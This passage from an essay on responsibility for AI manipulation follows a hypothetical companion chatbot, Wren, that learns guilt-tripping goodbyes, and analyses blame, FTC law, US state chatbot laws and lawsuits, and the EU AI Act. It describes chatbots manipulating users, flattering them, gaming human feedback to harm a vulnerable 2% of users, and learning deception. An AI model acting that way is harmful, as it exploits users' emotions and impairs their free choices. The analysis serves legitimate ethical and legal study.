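So far "the company" has stood in for particular people, but none of them may have had both the control and the knowledge that blame requires. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a policy that it is hard to say who is responsible for it. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) cites her when it warns that responsibility for autonomous AI agents may become so diffuse "as to lose its bite". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility gets harder to assign as systems get more complex.

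In Matthias's examples nobody has the missing knowledge, but in a case of many hands it is divided among several people. Wren's data scientist knows what the filter rewards. An analyst knows that returns are up, and a support worker knows that users are complaining about goodbyes. An engineer at the developer knows that the model can imitate reproachful characters from novels. Each is doing ordinary work, and anyone who had all four facts would quickly see the problem.

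One reply is that several people can be fully to blame for the same thing. If two people steal a piano together, each is fully to blame for the theft. The analyst therefore can't excuse herself just by pointing out that others were involved. But a person must have fallen short in some way to be to blame, and the support worker who passed the complaints on did not.

A company can make it clearer who fell short by assigning duties to roles in advance. If somebody's job is to read a hundred goodbyes before each release, and nobody reads them, we know whom to ask first. The danger is that the company gives this job to someone who can't stop a release. OpenAI's Model Behavior team noticed something wrong with the April 2025 update, and the company released it anyway. When a role carries a duty without the power to fulfil it, whoever designed the role deserves more blame than the person who holds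 it.

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that AI harms leave us with too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsible he means answerable, which is less than being to blame. On his account you are answerable for a harm if you caused it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that type, even if you did everything right. In an example he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should punish the driver, but we would think badly of him if he shrugged the death off as bad luck. He owes the parents an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care. After a crash involving a self-driving car, the engineers, testers, compliance officers and interface designers could all owe something similar.

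Kiener's view is disputed. David Shoemaker, for example, holds that people answer only for what reflects their judgement, and the lorry driver's accident doesn't. Being answerable also doesn't settle whom a user may resent, or how much. But Kiener's view would help a Wren user who gave up evenings with friends, because she could demand an explanation before anyone had proved fault. Twenty partial explanations from twenty employees would be little use to her, though, and Kiener agrees that the practical difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people.

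Assigning blame would be simpler if the company itself could bear it. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) compares companies with AI systems because both are non-human agents that pursue goals and affect the social world. If a company is an agent in its own right, it can be to blame even when no employee is. Wren's company could have brought the four facts together, and it had the power to change the filter. It can also do most of what we expect of someone who deserves blame, such as explaining, apologising, paying compensation and changing its behaviour.

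Critics worry that blaming a company lets its managers escape blame and harms shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong. These are good reasons not to blame the company alone, but they don't show that it is blameless.

### "The algorithm did it"

Blame is addressed to someone who can understand what they did wrong and behave better because of it. Wren's chatbot would apologise if a user who felt manipulated asked it to, but it would still reproach the next user who said goodnight. Retraining might stop this, but not by making the chatbot understand what it did wrong. List tentatively accepts that AI systems could be responsible agents under certain conditions, as he thinks companies can. Wren's chatbot is nowhere near meeting such conditions, since it doesn't even register whether its users return.

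The training process is an even worse candidate, because it consists of people choosing conversations, running the fine-tuning, comparing two versions and releasing one. Blaming the process leaves those people out. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, Diamantis (2021) explains that this creates a difficulty for the law, because liability attaches to injurious acts, only people act, and algorithms aren't people. His solution draws on corporate law.

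Nobody planned the goodbyes, which makes "the algorithm did it" partly true and should affect how harshly we judge the people involved. But if the explanation stops there, the user has nobody to demand an answer from, and the company doesn't learn which of its decisions to change. Companies made similar excuses before they had chatbots. *Corporate evil*, a book chapter by the Australian legal scholar Elise Bant, describes how they present even serious and repeated wrongdoing as "a problem with the system" or an administrative error. If a company hands a task to software partly so that nobody will have to account for the results, the excuse is itself a wrong, which some philosophers call agency laundering.

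Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps, where no person bears the blame, are welcome because machines can relieve people of tragic choices. Deciding which of two patients gets the only ventilator might be such a choice, since every option wrongs somebody. Wren's company can't use this defence, because a chatbot can say goodbye without wronging anyone.

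Users disagree about whom to hold responsible. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 people aged 18 to 29 about eleven scenarios, each pairing a manipulative chatbot reply with a neutral one. When the chatbot posed as a licensed professional, 22 participants held the company responsible, 8 the model and 2 the user. When it made up a list of academic references, 13 held the model responsible and 11 the company. When it flattered someone about their IQ, six held the user responsible. In some scenarios, one or two people blamed nobody.

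Participants who saw a reply as deceptive often attributed it to deliberate design. Those who hadn't noticed the manipulation, or thought it normal, more often blamed the model or the user. This matters for companies that wait for complaints, because the users a chatbot manipulates most subtly may be the least likely to think the company has done anything wrong. But the study was small, and participants judged hypothetical cases. Each kind of manipulation appeared in only one scenario, so we can't tell whether flattery in general leads people to blame the user or only this example did. The results also reflect what people believe about responsibility, which may differ from who is actually responsible.

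One participant thought that a disclaimer put the company in "a grey area". Character.ai reminds users that its characters aren't real people, and Replika warns that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that such warnings shift the burden onto users and leave the design unchanged. A warning would do especially little to prevent guilt. In the research on companion apps' goodbyes, many people answered politely to avoid offending a chatbot, though they presumably knew it was one.

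### Reading a company's intention from its systems

A company might have intended to manipulate people even if nobody who worked there did. *Catching the Corporate Conscience* (Bant, 2022) proposes a model called "systems intentionality", in which a company's state of mind shows in its systems, policies and practices. The law has more often treated a senior person's state of mind as the company's. *Corporate Culture and Systems Intentionality* (Bant and Faugno, 2024) points out that this rewards ignorance in large companies, because directors who never hear about misconduct can't have intended it.

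The main example is Rolls-Royce, which paid bribes in several countries over many years. In one case, the employee who mainly dealt with a corrupt executive at a customer's company resigned, and the remaining employees carried on as before. Bribery was routine in that part of the business and didn't depend on any one employee.

Bant and Faugno define a system of conduct as a coordinated set of steps that people or machines carry out to achieve some aim. A company that runs such a system is presumed to intend the conduct and to know the system's main features, and it has to produce evidence if it claims to have made a mistake. It also intended a particular harm if the system could effectively produce only that result. It may have intended the harm, too, if the system was meant to run for a long time, was bound to cause serious harm, and had no checks to catch it, because leaving out the checks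 then counts as part of the design. In their example of software that charges fees, a company that puts honesty first will have it charge nothing without clear authorisation, while a company that puts profit first will let it charge until somebody intervenes.

Wren's filter, fine-tuning, A/B tests and releases form a system for bringing users back. On this model, the company intends to run that system and knows its main features, including that nobody reads the conversations. It is harder to show that, in the early months, the company intended to make users feel guilty, because the system could have produced other results and no study has shown that training on retention must produce manipulation. During that period, the company seems to have been reckless at most. The case for intention is much stronger once the company has received complaints and changed nothing.

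The Law Commission of England and Wales considered the model but didn't recommend adopting it immediately. It doubted that the model could establish the specific knowledge that most offences require. In its example, a firm's head of customer relations knows a debtor is about to default. The finance director knows the firm can't survive without the payment. The chair, unaware of the coming default, announces that the firm is sound. Bant and Faugno accept that the firm probably didn't lie, because the three people's roles weren't connected. If the firm had arranged to keep bad news from the board, they would call it reckless or wilfully blind. By the same reasoning, a lot would depend on whether complaints at Wren's company were supposed to reach the product team.

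A more serious problem is that the same system can be described in several ways. What Wren's company runs could be called "a system for bringing users back" or "a system for making lonely people feel guilty", and people would condemn it only under the second description. This problem hardly arises with bribery, because paying the bribe is one of the system's steps. Nobody at Wren's company set up a step that makes users feel guilty; the system does that because of what the model learned. If we treat every effect of a system as part of its purpose, we can't distinguish a company that designed guilt trips from one that failed to look for them.

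### Judging conduct without looking for an intention

The approach Ayres and Balkin (2024) take in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* would not require finding an intention to manipulate. They describe AI programs as agents that act for people and create risks but have no intentions, and argue that the law already has ways to handle intentions that are absent or hard to determine. It can ascribe an intention, for example by treating people who knew a result was substantially certain as having intended it, or it can disregard what people were thinking and judge them by whether they behaved reasonably.

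One proposal combines two methods. Courts would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. The people who design, train and offer the program would also have to take reasonable care, even in areas of law where a human would be liable only for acting knowingly or on purpose. Each company's duty would depend on its part in making the product.

Their main argument is that the law often considers what somebody was thinking in order to protect liberty, because speakers who feared a lawsuit over every honest mistake would say less. A program has no liberty to protect and doesn't fear lawsuits. Ayres and Balkin also think nobody should get a lower duty of care by replacing a person with an AI. Imagine that Wren's company employed people to chat by telephone and paid them for each caller who rang again the next day. If they started making callers feel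 guilty for hanging up, few people would accept the company's excuse that nobody had told them to.

The people who build programs would be the ones liable, though, and fear of liability might lead a company to make its chatbot colder than its users want. Ayres and Balkin could reply that reasonable care doesn't require a company to remove every risk, and they favour a negligence standard partly because it is flexible. But that flexibility leaves courts to decide how much warmth is reasonable and what a developer should have foreseen.

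By contrast, Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, set out factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without making the AI a legal person. They cite experiments in which AI agents stuck to goals and devised their own strategies. Their approach would change little for Wren's chatbot, but it could matter a great deal for one that plans how to raise its return rate.

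A standard of reasonable care also does little to show how bad a company's conduct was. Bant and Faugno make this complaint about English offences of "failure to prevent", under which a company is guilty if it lacked adequate procedures to stop people acting for it from committing a crime such as bribery. An offence defined only as a failure can mislabel a company that chose to profit from the wrongdoing. Reasonable care is the right standard for Wren's first months, when the company could have read the goodbyes and didn't. Calling the company careless after the forty complaints would understate how badly it behaved.

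## Does American consumer protection law require proof of intent?

American consumer protection law mostly does not require proof of intent. The main federal statute, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can usually prove either without showing that anybody meant to mislead or harm consumers. Section 5 is therefore an effect-based standard, a legal test based on what a practice does to people. An intent-based standard would require proof that someone aimed at the prohibited result.

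This removes one obstacle for an FTC lawyer bringing a case over Wren's goodbyes, since nobody could prove an intent to manipulate in the early months. She would still have trouble showing the kind of injury the law requires. If she sought money, the company's state of mind would matter again.

### Deception

In a policy statement addressed to Congress, the FTC (1983) said that a practice is deceptive if a company says, leaves out or does something material that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances. Something is material if it is likely to affect what people choose or do about a product.

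A federal appeals court applied this test in January 2026 to Corpay, which sells fuel cards to businesses. Corpay had advertised "fuel only" cards that could also pay for snacks and beer. The FTC's *Complaint Counsel's Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) reproduces the ruling, in which the court repeated that a practice may be deceptive "without proof of intent". The court added that an advertisement can be likely to deceive even if no customer complains. This would help in chatbot cases, because people may not notice subtle manipulation.

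Corpay was not a hard test of the rule about intent, though, because the company's own training slides called "fuel only" a "misnomer" and the court found that it had deliberately kept customers from learning about its fees. Evidence like this also makes a case easier to prove. Under the 1983 statement, the FTC presumes that a claim is material if the seller knew or should have known it was false, and that a consumer's reading of a claim is reasonable if the company intended it. Without such evidence, the FTC may need a consumer survey.

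One way to apply the test is to look at what the chatbot Wren tells users. "I suppose I'll just wait here" implies that Wren waits, which is false. The company would answer that no reasonable adult believes this. The FTC accepts that a business isn't liable for every misunderstanding, such as the belief that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a practice "affects or is directed primarily to" a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would respond. Terminally ill people, for example, may be more easily deceived by a promised cure.

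The word "affects" doesn't require the company to have chosen its victims. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to single out the 2% of users who rewarded harmful replies, without being told to. The FTC could argue that the relevant consumer is a reasonable member of that 2%. That would stretch a rule written with advertisements in mind, but it follows the wording.

Much manipulation involves no false claim. A chatbot that writes "You always leave so early" may be right, and the user can feel guilty without believing anything untrue. Flattery raises a different problem, because praise is usually an opinion. The FTC generally acts against opinions only if they aren't honestly held, if they misrepresent the speaker's qualifications or grounds, or if people reasonably take them as statements of fact. It is unclear what it would mean for a chatbot to hold an opinion honestly.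 The last exception fits better, because someone who asks whether a business plan would work and hears that it is brilliant may reasonably take the answer as an assessment of the plan.

The FTC could also apply the test to what the company tells people about its chatbot. Suppose Wren's website promises "a friend who only wants what's best for you". The FTC could compare that promise with how the company filtered its training conversations. This case would be simpler because people at the company wrote the promise and the FTC wouldn't have to interpret thousands of conversations.

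The company could protect itself by promising less, but probably not by adding a disclaimer in small print. Corpay used small-print disclosures, and the court noted that Corpay's employees had larger versions so that they could read them.

### Unfairness

The unfairness test suits guilt trips better than the deception test, because a practice can be unfair even if everything the company says is true. Under Section 5, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. The injury must also outweigh any benefits to consumers or competition.

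The FTC once considered a company's character as well. In 1964 its criteria included whether a practice was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". In a 1980 policy statement, the FTC told Congress that it had never relied on this factor alone and would not do so in future. In a 1985 D.C. Circuit case, lenders challenged an FTC rule against certain loan terms, including some that let a lender collect a borrower's wages without going to court. They argued that the FTC could call a practice unfair only if the seller had used deceit, coercion or concealment, but the court upheld the rule. Congress wrote the cost-benefit test into the statute in 1994, according to a 2003 FTC speech.

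The 1980 statement also gives an example of a danger that nobody intended. Philip Morris had given away sample razor blades in a way that let small children get hold of them. The company was presumably trying to attract customers, much as Wren's filter was meant to retain them.

Substantial injury is the hardest element to prove against Wren. It usually means lost money or a risk to health and safety, and the statement says that emotional impact "will not ordinarily make a practice unfair". A footnote allows that emotional effects might count in an extreme case where someone can clearly demonstrate a tangible injury, but a pang of guilt at bedtime falls far short of that.

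The FTC could make a better argument about subscription fees, because it counts a small harm to many people as substantial. Suppose Wren costs $10 a month and guilt keeps 4,000 subscribers paying for three extra months. Together they would lose $120,000. The FTC would have to show that guilt caused them to stay, and the company's own A/B test might help, because it compares similar groups of users who received different versions. But the test measured daily returns to the app, and a person who opens the app more often doesn't necessarily subscribe for longer.

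The injury requirement is easier to meet when a product threatens serious physical harm than when it takes a little time and peace of mind from many people. A therapy chatbot that encourages a user's drinking, for example, creates a health risk whether or not its makers knew it had learned to do this.

Wren's company would also argue that users could avoid the harm by closing the app. The FTC normally relies on people to make their own choices, but it steps in when a seller "unreasonably creates or takes advantage of an obstacle" to free decisions. The FTC concedes that people can in some sense avoid almost any injury, for instance by hiring experts to test every product, so it considers what they can practicably do.

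Its precedents include a case against the Arthur Murray dance studios, where teams of salesmen used emotional pressure and refused to let a customer leave the room until she signed a contract. Wren's chatbot also pressures people who are trying to leave, but it can't physically stop them. The same statement covers undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as cancer patients offered fraudulent cures, but only when it involves "coercive-like practices" that cause significant injury.

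A child, or someone who depends on Wren for company, has a stronger claim than an adult who recognises the guilt trip and goes to bed anyway, because that adult has avoided the harm. In the study of companion apps' goodbyes, most people who wrote back after a manipulative farewell repeated that they wanted to leave. This suggests the messages interfered with a decision people had already made, but only for a few minutes.

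The remaining element is whether the benefits outweigh the harm, which depends largely on which benefits the FTC counts. The company has a good defence if the FTC counts the comfort that lonely people get from Wren as a whole, but if it counts only the benefits of reproaching users, the company has to explain what users gain from that.

So the FTC would have a weak unfairness case over Wren's first months, but the absence of intent wouldn't be the reason.

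### When the FTC has to prove knowledge

The FTC can get an order to stop a practice more easily than it can get money, as the think tank TechFreedom (2021) noted in a letter to two senators about the agency's powers. When a practice breaks no specific rule, Section 19 of the FTC Act allows refunds only if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was "dishonest or fraudulent". TechFreedom supports this stricter requirement because "unfair or deceptive" is a vague standard, and companies should have fair notice of what the law forbids before they have to pay.

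Fines also depend on knowledge. According to the plain-language summary in *Title 15, §45*, the FTC can sue for civil penalties when a company broke a rule "with actual knowledge or obvious notice". In the FTC's case against Corpay, the chief executive's personal liability depended on what he knew. The court upheld it on four counts, but not on the "fuel only" advertisements, because the FTC hadn't established that he knew enough about them.

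| What the FTC wants | What it must show about state of mind |
|---|---|
| An order to stop an unfair or deceptive practice | Nothing |
| Refunds, where the company broke no specific rule | A reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent |
| Civil penalties for breaking a rule | The company knew, or the circumstances made it obvious |
| Personal liability for an executive | The executive had some knowledge of the conduct |

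Wren's forty complaints therefore matter legally as well as morally, because a court could more easily call the company's conduct dishonest after they arrived. The drawback is that a company faces less legal risk if it never reads its chatbot's conversations. Tests based on what a reasonable person would have known reduce that advantage but don't remove it.

The FTC's case against Amazon shows how a company's knowledge can be used against it. In 2023 the FTC accused Amazon of using dark patterns to sign people up for Prime, its subscription service, and of making Prime hard to cancel. Staff had named the cancellation process "Iliad", after Homer's long epic, and the FTC quoted internal messages to show that staff knew about the problem. It sued under Section 5 and under the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act, which requires clear terms, informed consent and a simple way to stop recurring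 charges.

In September 2025, shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the second law by taking billing details before disclosing the terms. Amazon then settled for $2.5 billion without admitting wrongdoing. Of that, $1 billion was a civil penalty and the rest was for refunds.

Because Amazon settled, the court never decided whether the cancellation process was unfair under Section 5. The case also concerned screens that people had designed and discussed, while nobody discussed Wren's goodbyes. The case would be a closer precedent if Wren let users cancel by telling the chatbot, and the chatbot had learned to plead with them. The company would then have to show that users still had a simple way to stop the charges despite the pleading.

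The FTC has also started to examine chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.ai's owner, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they test for harm. Such orders let the FTC study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it can use them to obtain the internal records that would show whether a behaviour was designed or learned.

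A separate FTC investigation began in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026) cites CBS and ABC reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts, though the reports didn't specify the conduct. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* in October that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic over consumer harms.

### California's definition of a dark pattern

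California's privacy law sets an unusually clear standard based on effect. It defines a dark pattern as a user interface "designed or manipulated with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing" a person's autonomy, decisions or choices. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Enforcement Advisory No. 2024-02* (2024) states, "Dark patterns are about effect, not intent."

The regulations behind that slogan, as California adopted them in 2023, do give intent some weight, but it isn't decisive. A business that didn't mean to impair people's choices may still be using a dark pattern if it knows its design has that effect and doesn't fix it. Deliberate ignorance of the effect can also count against the business. These provisions closely fit Wren's company after the complaints.

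The law is narrow, however, and mostly concerns choices about personal data, such as whether to let a company sell it. Agreement that a company obtains through a dark pattern isn't valid consent. The California Privacy Protection Agency tells businesses to offer symmetrical choices, so that refusing takes no longer than agreeing. A banner that offers only "yes" and "ask me later" fails this test.

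A conversation with a chatbot is arguably a user interface, though the agency's examples are all banners, buttons and menus. People operate a chatbot app by talking to it, and the wording of a reply can steer them as well as the colour of a button can. Suppose a user asks Wren, a chatbot, to delete her data, and it replies, "You'd erase everything we've shared?" If Wren accepts her consent in one message but argues for three messages when she withdraws it, the choice is not symmetrical. It would be odd if the company could escape the rule by replacing a menu with a chatbot.

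Wren's ordinary goodbyes would still fall outside the rule, because a user who says goodnight isn't making a choice about her data. The court order against Corpay uses a broader version of the same idea. Under that order, consent to charges doesn't count if the company obtains it through a "practice or user interface" that has the substantial effect of impairing free choice. Because the order covers any such "practice", a lawyer who relied on it wouldn't need to decide whether a conversation is an interface. But the order binds only Corpay and concerns only charges.

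### State laws written for AI

Texas chose an intent-based standard. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, forbids developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime. The ban doesn't cover guilt trips, and even a chatbot that encouraged self-harm wouldn't violate it if the chatbot had learned to do so from users' approval and nobody had wanted it to.

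A company that learned of such behaviour and did nothing about it would be a harder case, because tolerating a result isn't clearly the same as aiming at it. An intent requirement protects developers whose general-purpose models produce something terrible despite reasonable precautions, but also developers who took no precautions. Texas also has an ordinary consumer protection law, so the state could still sue over deceptive claims.

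California and New York instead require companion chatbots to have specific features. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires chatbots to remind users that they aren't talking to a human, both at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. It also requires a procedure for responding to signs of suicidal thoughts. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, has a similar requirement about suicide. It also requires a chatbot to suggest a break every three hours if the company knows the user is a minor. Anyone injured by a violation of the California law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

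These laws don't require proof of intent, because leaving out a required feature is enough to break them. But neither law, as passed in 2025, restricts the techniques a chatbot may use to keep people talking. An earlier draft of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision before the bill passed. Wren could therefore give a 15-year-old the break reminder that California requires and still reproach her for taking the break.

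California went further in September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed a set of bills to protect children online that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Limiting sessions has a practical advantage over banning manipulation, because a regulator can measure time without deciding why a child stayed. But a chatbot can make a user feel guilty in one short message, and limits meant for children don't protect lonely adults.

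### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

Several states have sued under older, more general laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expected other plaintiffs to use the suit as a model, whether or not Florida won.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed their own suits. They accuse OpenAI of violating their consumer protection laws, according to *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults* (Phillips, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. Some add other claims, such as Montana's claim under state privacy law over data collection.

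The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. This is the simpler kind of deception case, in which a court compares a company's promises with its product. The states mostly emphasise harms that are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as encouragement of suicide, violence and delusions, and dangerous medical advice.

Bernard and Hendrix report that the states cite ChatGPT's sycophancy and its imitation of human emotion as supporting evidence that OpenAI was working to manipulate users, increase engagement and make people dependent. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes a similar argument that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and then abused that trust.

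These are allegations, and the claim that OpenAI engineered the flattery conflicts with the company's account of the April 2025 update, in which nobody had planned it. The states' main claim could survive even if a court believed that account, because a promise of safety can mislead people whether the company designed the flattery or failed to catch it. But the states would find it harder to portray OpenAI as a manipulator, and they might recover less.

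Some state consumer protection laws take a company's state of mind into account, which helps explain why the attorneys general suing OpenAI allege a guilty one. *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (Common Dreams, 2026) quotes the phrase "Willful, Dangerous, Reckless, and Unlawful Conduct" in its headline. Arizona's consumer fraud law reserves civil penalties for wilful violations, but a violation counts as wilful if the company should have known that its conduct was of a prohibited kind. Iowa generally needn't prove intent to obtain an order or reimbursement. Kansas law requires knowledge, reason to know or wilfulness for some kinds of deception. The same facts about ChatGPT could therefore lead to different results in different states.

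The best evidence that the company knew of the dangers may come from inside it. The states say whistleblowers and internal watchdogs had made the dangers clear. Employees' accounts to reporters about the April update support part of this claim. OpenAI could hardly claim it acted in ignorance when it restored another sycophantic version.

OpenAI replies that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect. It also mentions parental controls and break reminders. The reminders could help its defence, but they also raise the question of why the idea had stalled for months.

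California and Oregon sued OpenAI in November 2026. Oregon's suit concerns child safety (Campbell, *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*, 2026). KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that California accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and of developing models that could endanger the public. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. This theory could make knowledge important again. California courts held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing that it was dangerous.

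The states are following a strategy that worked against Meta, which agreed to pay $942 million over similar claims about social media. But a settlement doesn't establish what the law requires. Florida and the eight October states are suing in nine state courts, so nine judges may have to decide whether it matters that OpenAI never meant its chatbot to flatter anyone.

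## How does European law treat manipulation that is an effect but not an aim?

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation, and a company can probably break the ban without aiming to manipulate anyone. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, so it covered the period when OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter users that April, although national authorities couldn't enforce it until August. A company that breaks it risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

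The EU's executive body explains how it reads the ban in the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). It lists four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques have "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and so lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
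4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the behaviour and the harm.

Wren's company meets the first condition by offering its app in the EU. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but the exemption wouldn't cover an A/B test on the app's users. The company must also keep the app lawful after release, so it couldn't defend itself by showing that Wren was harmless at launch and later learned to reproach people.

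### "Purposefully manipulative"

The second and third conditions seem to conflict, because "purposefully" suggests that someone must intend the manipulation, while "or the effect" suggests that no one has to.

Both phrases entered the law during negotiation. The Commission's original 2021 proposal covered only subliminal techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. A guilt trip in plain text, for example, isn't subliminal, so it wouldn't have been covered. Cohen (2023) argued that the proposal wouldn't deal with systems that find and exploit weaknesses in how individuals make decisions. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" and to cover distortion that is merely an effect. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a series by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes the second change as extending the ban to cases where nobody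 intended to change behaviour.

A lawyer for Wren's company could reconcile the two phrases in its favour by arguing that "purposefully" describes the technique, while "effect" describes what the technique does to people. Suppose a company told its chatbot to sulk because sulking seemed charming, and users then stayed up late to console it. The company chose the technique on purpose, but the distortion was only an effect. On this reading, the ban would cover that company but not Wren's in its first months, because nobody there had chosen reproach as a technique.

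The Commission reads the phrase more broadly, to include techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in a way that undermines their free choice, and systems that "manipulate individuals without any human intending them to do so". It says, citing Carroll and colleagues, that a system may learn manipulation from training data that contains a lot of it. Or the system may learn to "game" the human feedback used to train it, as the chatbots in the experiment by Williams and colleagues did. The Commission also says that a system may learn to deceive simply because deception improves its performance.

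These guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved a draft in February 2025, and the final version is dated 29 July. The Commission also says that Article 5 should be read narrowly because the fines are so high. The company's lawyer would certainly quote that, although it is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own broad reading of "purposefully".

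I think the Commission's reading is nonetheless the stronger one.

The ban is meant to protect people's ability to choose, and learned manipulation can impair that ability as much as planned manipulation. A regulator might also avoid the problem by relying on deception, which the Commission treats as a separate category and describes without the word "purposefully". But like the FTC, it would then struggle to show that Wren's goodbyes mislead anyone.

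### The exception for incidental manipulation

The Commission exempts manipulation that is "merely incidental" if the provider has taken suitable measures to prevent and reduce any significant harm that is reasonably likely. Wren's owner counts as a provider under the Act.

The guidelines don't define "incidental". The Commission says the ban also covers manipulation that a model has merely picked up from its training data, so it might cover even the 5% of Wren's goodbyes that were reproachful at the start. That counts against taking "incidental" to mean behaviour that persists for some reason other than its success, which would be close to the condition that Pepp and colleagues proposed. The Commission's clearest example of something incidental is a case of deception, a chatbot that sometimes makes up facts. It may fall outside the ban if its provider has warned users, built in safeguards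 and kept it out of sensitive areas such as health.

Wren's company took no preventive measures, so it couldn't use the exception however broadly a court read it. A competitor that read samples of its chatbot's goodbyes before each release but missed the pattern would have a much better claim to the exception.

The exception makes the ban less purely effect-based than its wording suggests. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot unintentionally pushes users into dangerous habits, such as exercising without rest or water, which could cause a heart attack. The Commission says the ban applies because the chatbot can distort users' behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the provider hasn't taken appropriate measures to prevent it. The Commission also considers whether the provider could reasonably have foreseen the harm. A regulator following the guidelines would therefore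 ask much the same questions as a court deciding whether a company had been negligent.

Lawmakers wrote a similar test into the Act itself when they amended it in 2026. A new ban covers AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it applies to a provider if such images are the system's purpose, or if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Article 5(1)(a) contains no such wording, so a company accused of manipulation has only the non-binding guidelines to support a defence based on its safeguards. A court might infer from the difference that lawmakers did not intend safeguards to count under Article 5(1)(a).

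### Would Wren's goodbyes be illegal?

If a court accepts that reproach can be "purposefully manipulative" without a human purpose, it would then have to decide whether the reproach distorts behaviour enough. About six more users in every hundred come back after Wren's reproachful goodbyes than after its other goodbyes, and those six make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A regulator wouldn't have to prove that this had happened, because the technique only has to be capable of distorting behaviour.

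It would have to show that the goodbyes appreciably impair users' ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires some understanding of how the system may affect one's behaviour, and Wren's users know nothing about the filter. A user who recognises the guilt trip may still be protected, since the ban also covers people who notice an influence but can't resist it. The law is broader here than definitions that require manipulation to be covert. But a user who could easily have ignored the message, and came back because she felt like it, hasn't lost much of her ability to choose.

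Regulators would normally consider the average person in the affected group. When manipulation is personalised, the Commission allows them to consider particular individuals instead. This matters for chatbots like the one that learned to mistreat 2% of its users, because that chatbot's average user received good advice.

A case against Wren would most likely fail on the requirement of significant harm. Two of the Commission's examples are companion apps. The first uses emotional cues to make people dependent on it and encourages addiction-like behaviour, which could lead to harms such as suicide. The Commission considers that harm significant. The second has a human-like design that makes users more engaged, but it is outside the ban because it isn't likely to cause serious harm or "unhealthy attachment and dependency". Wren could resemble either app, depending on the user.

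A regulator assessing the harm would consider how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. A pang of guilt at bedtime is mild and brief, but it might contribute to something worse if it recurs every night for a year. The Commission recognises that psychological harm can build up slowly.

Under European law, small harms to many users wouldn't be enough. In the United States, the FTC could add up many subscribers' small losses and call the total a substantial injury. The European Commission treats scale as relevant, but it also says that the effects on individuals must always be "material and significant". The best European case against Wren would therefore be about the few users who came to depend on it and withdrew from their friends or stopped sleeping properly.

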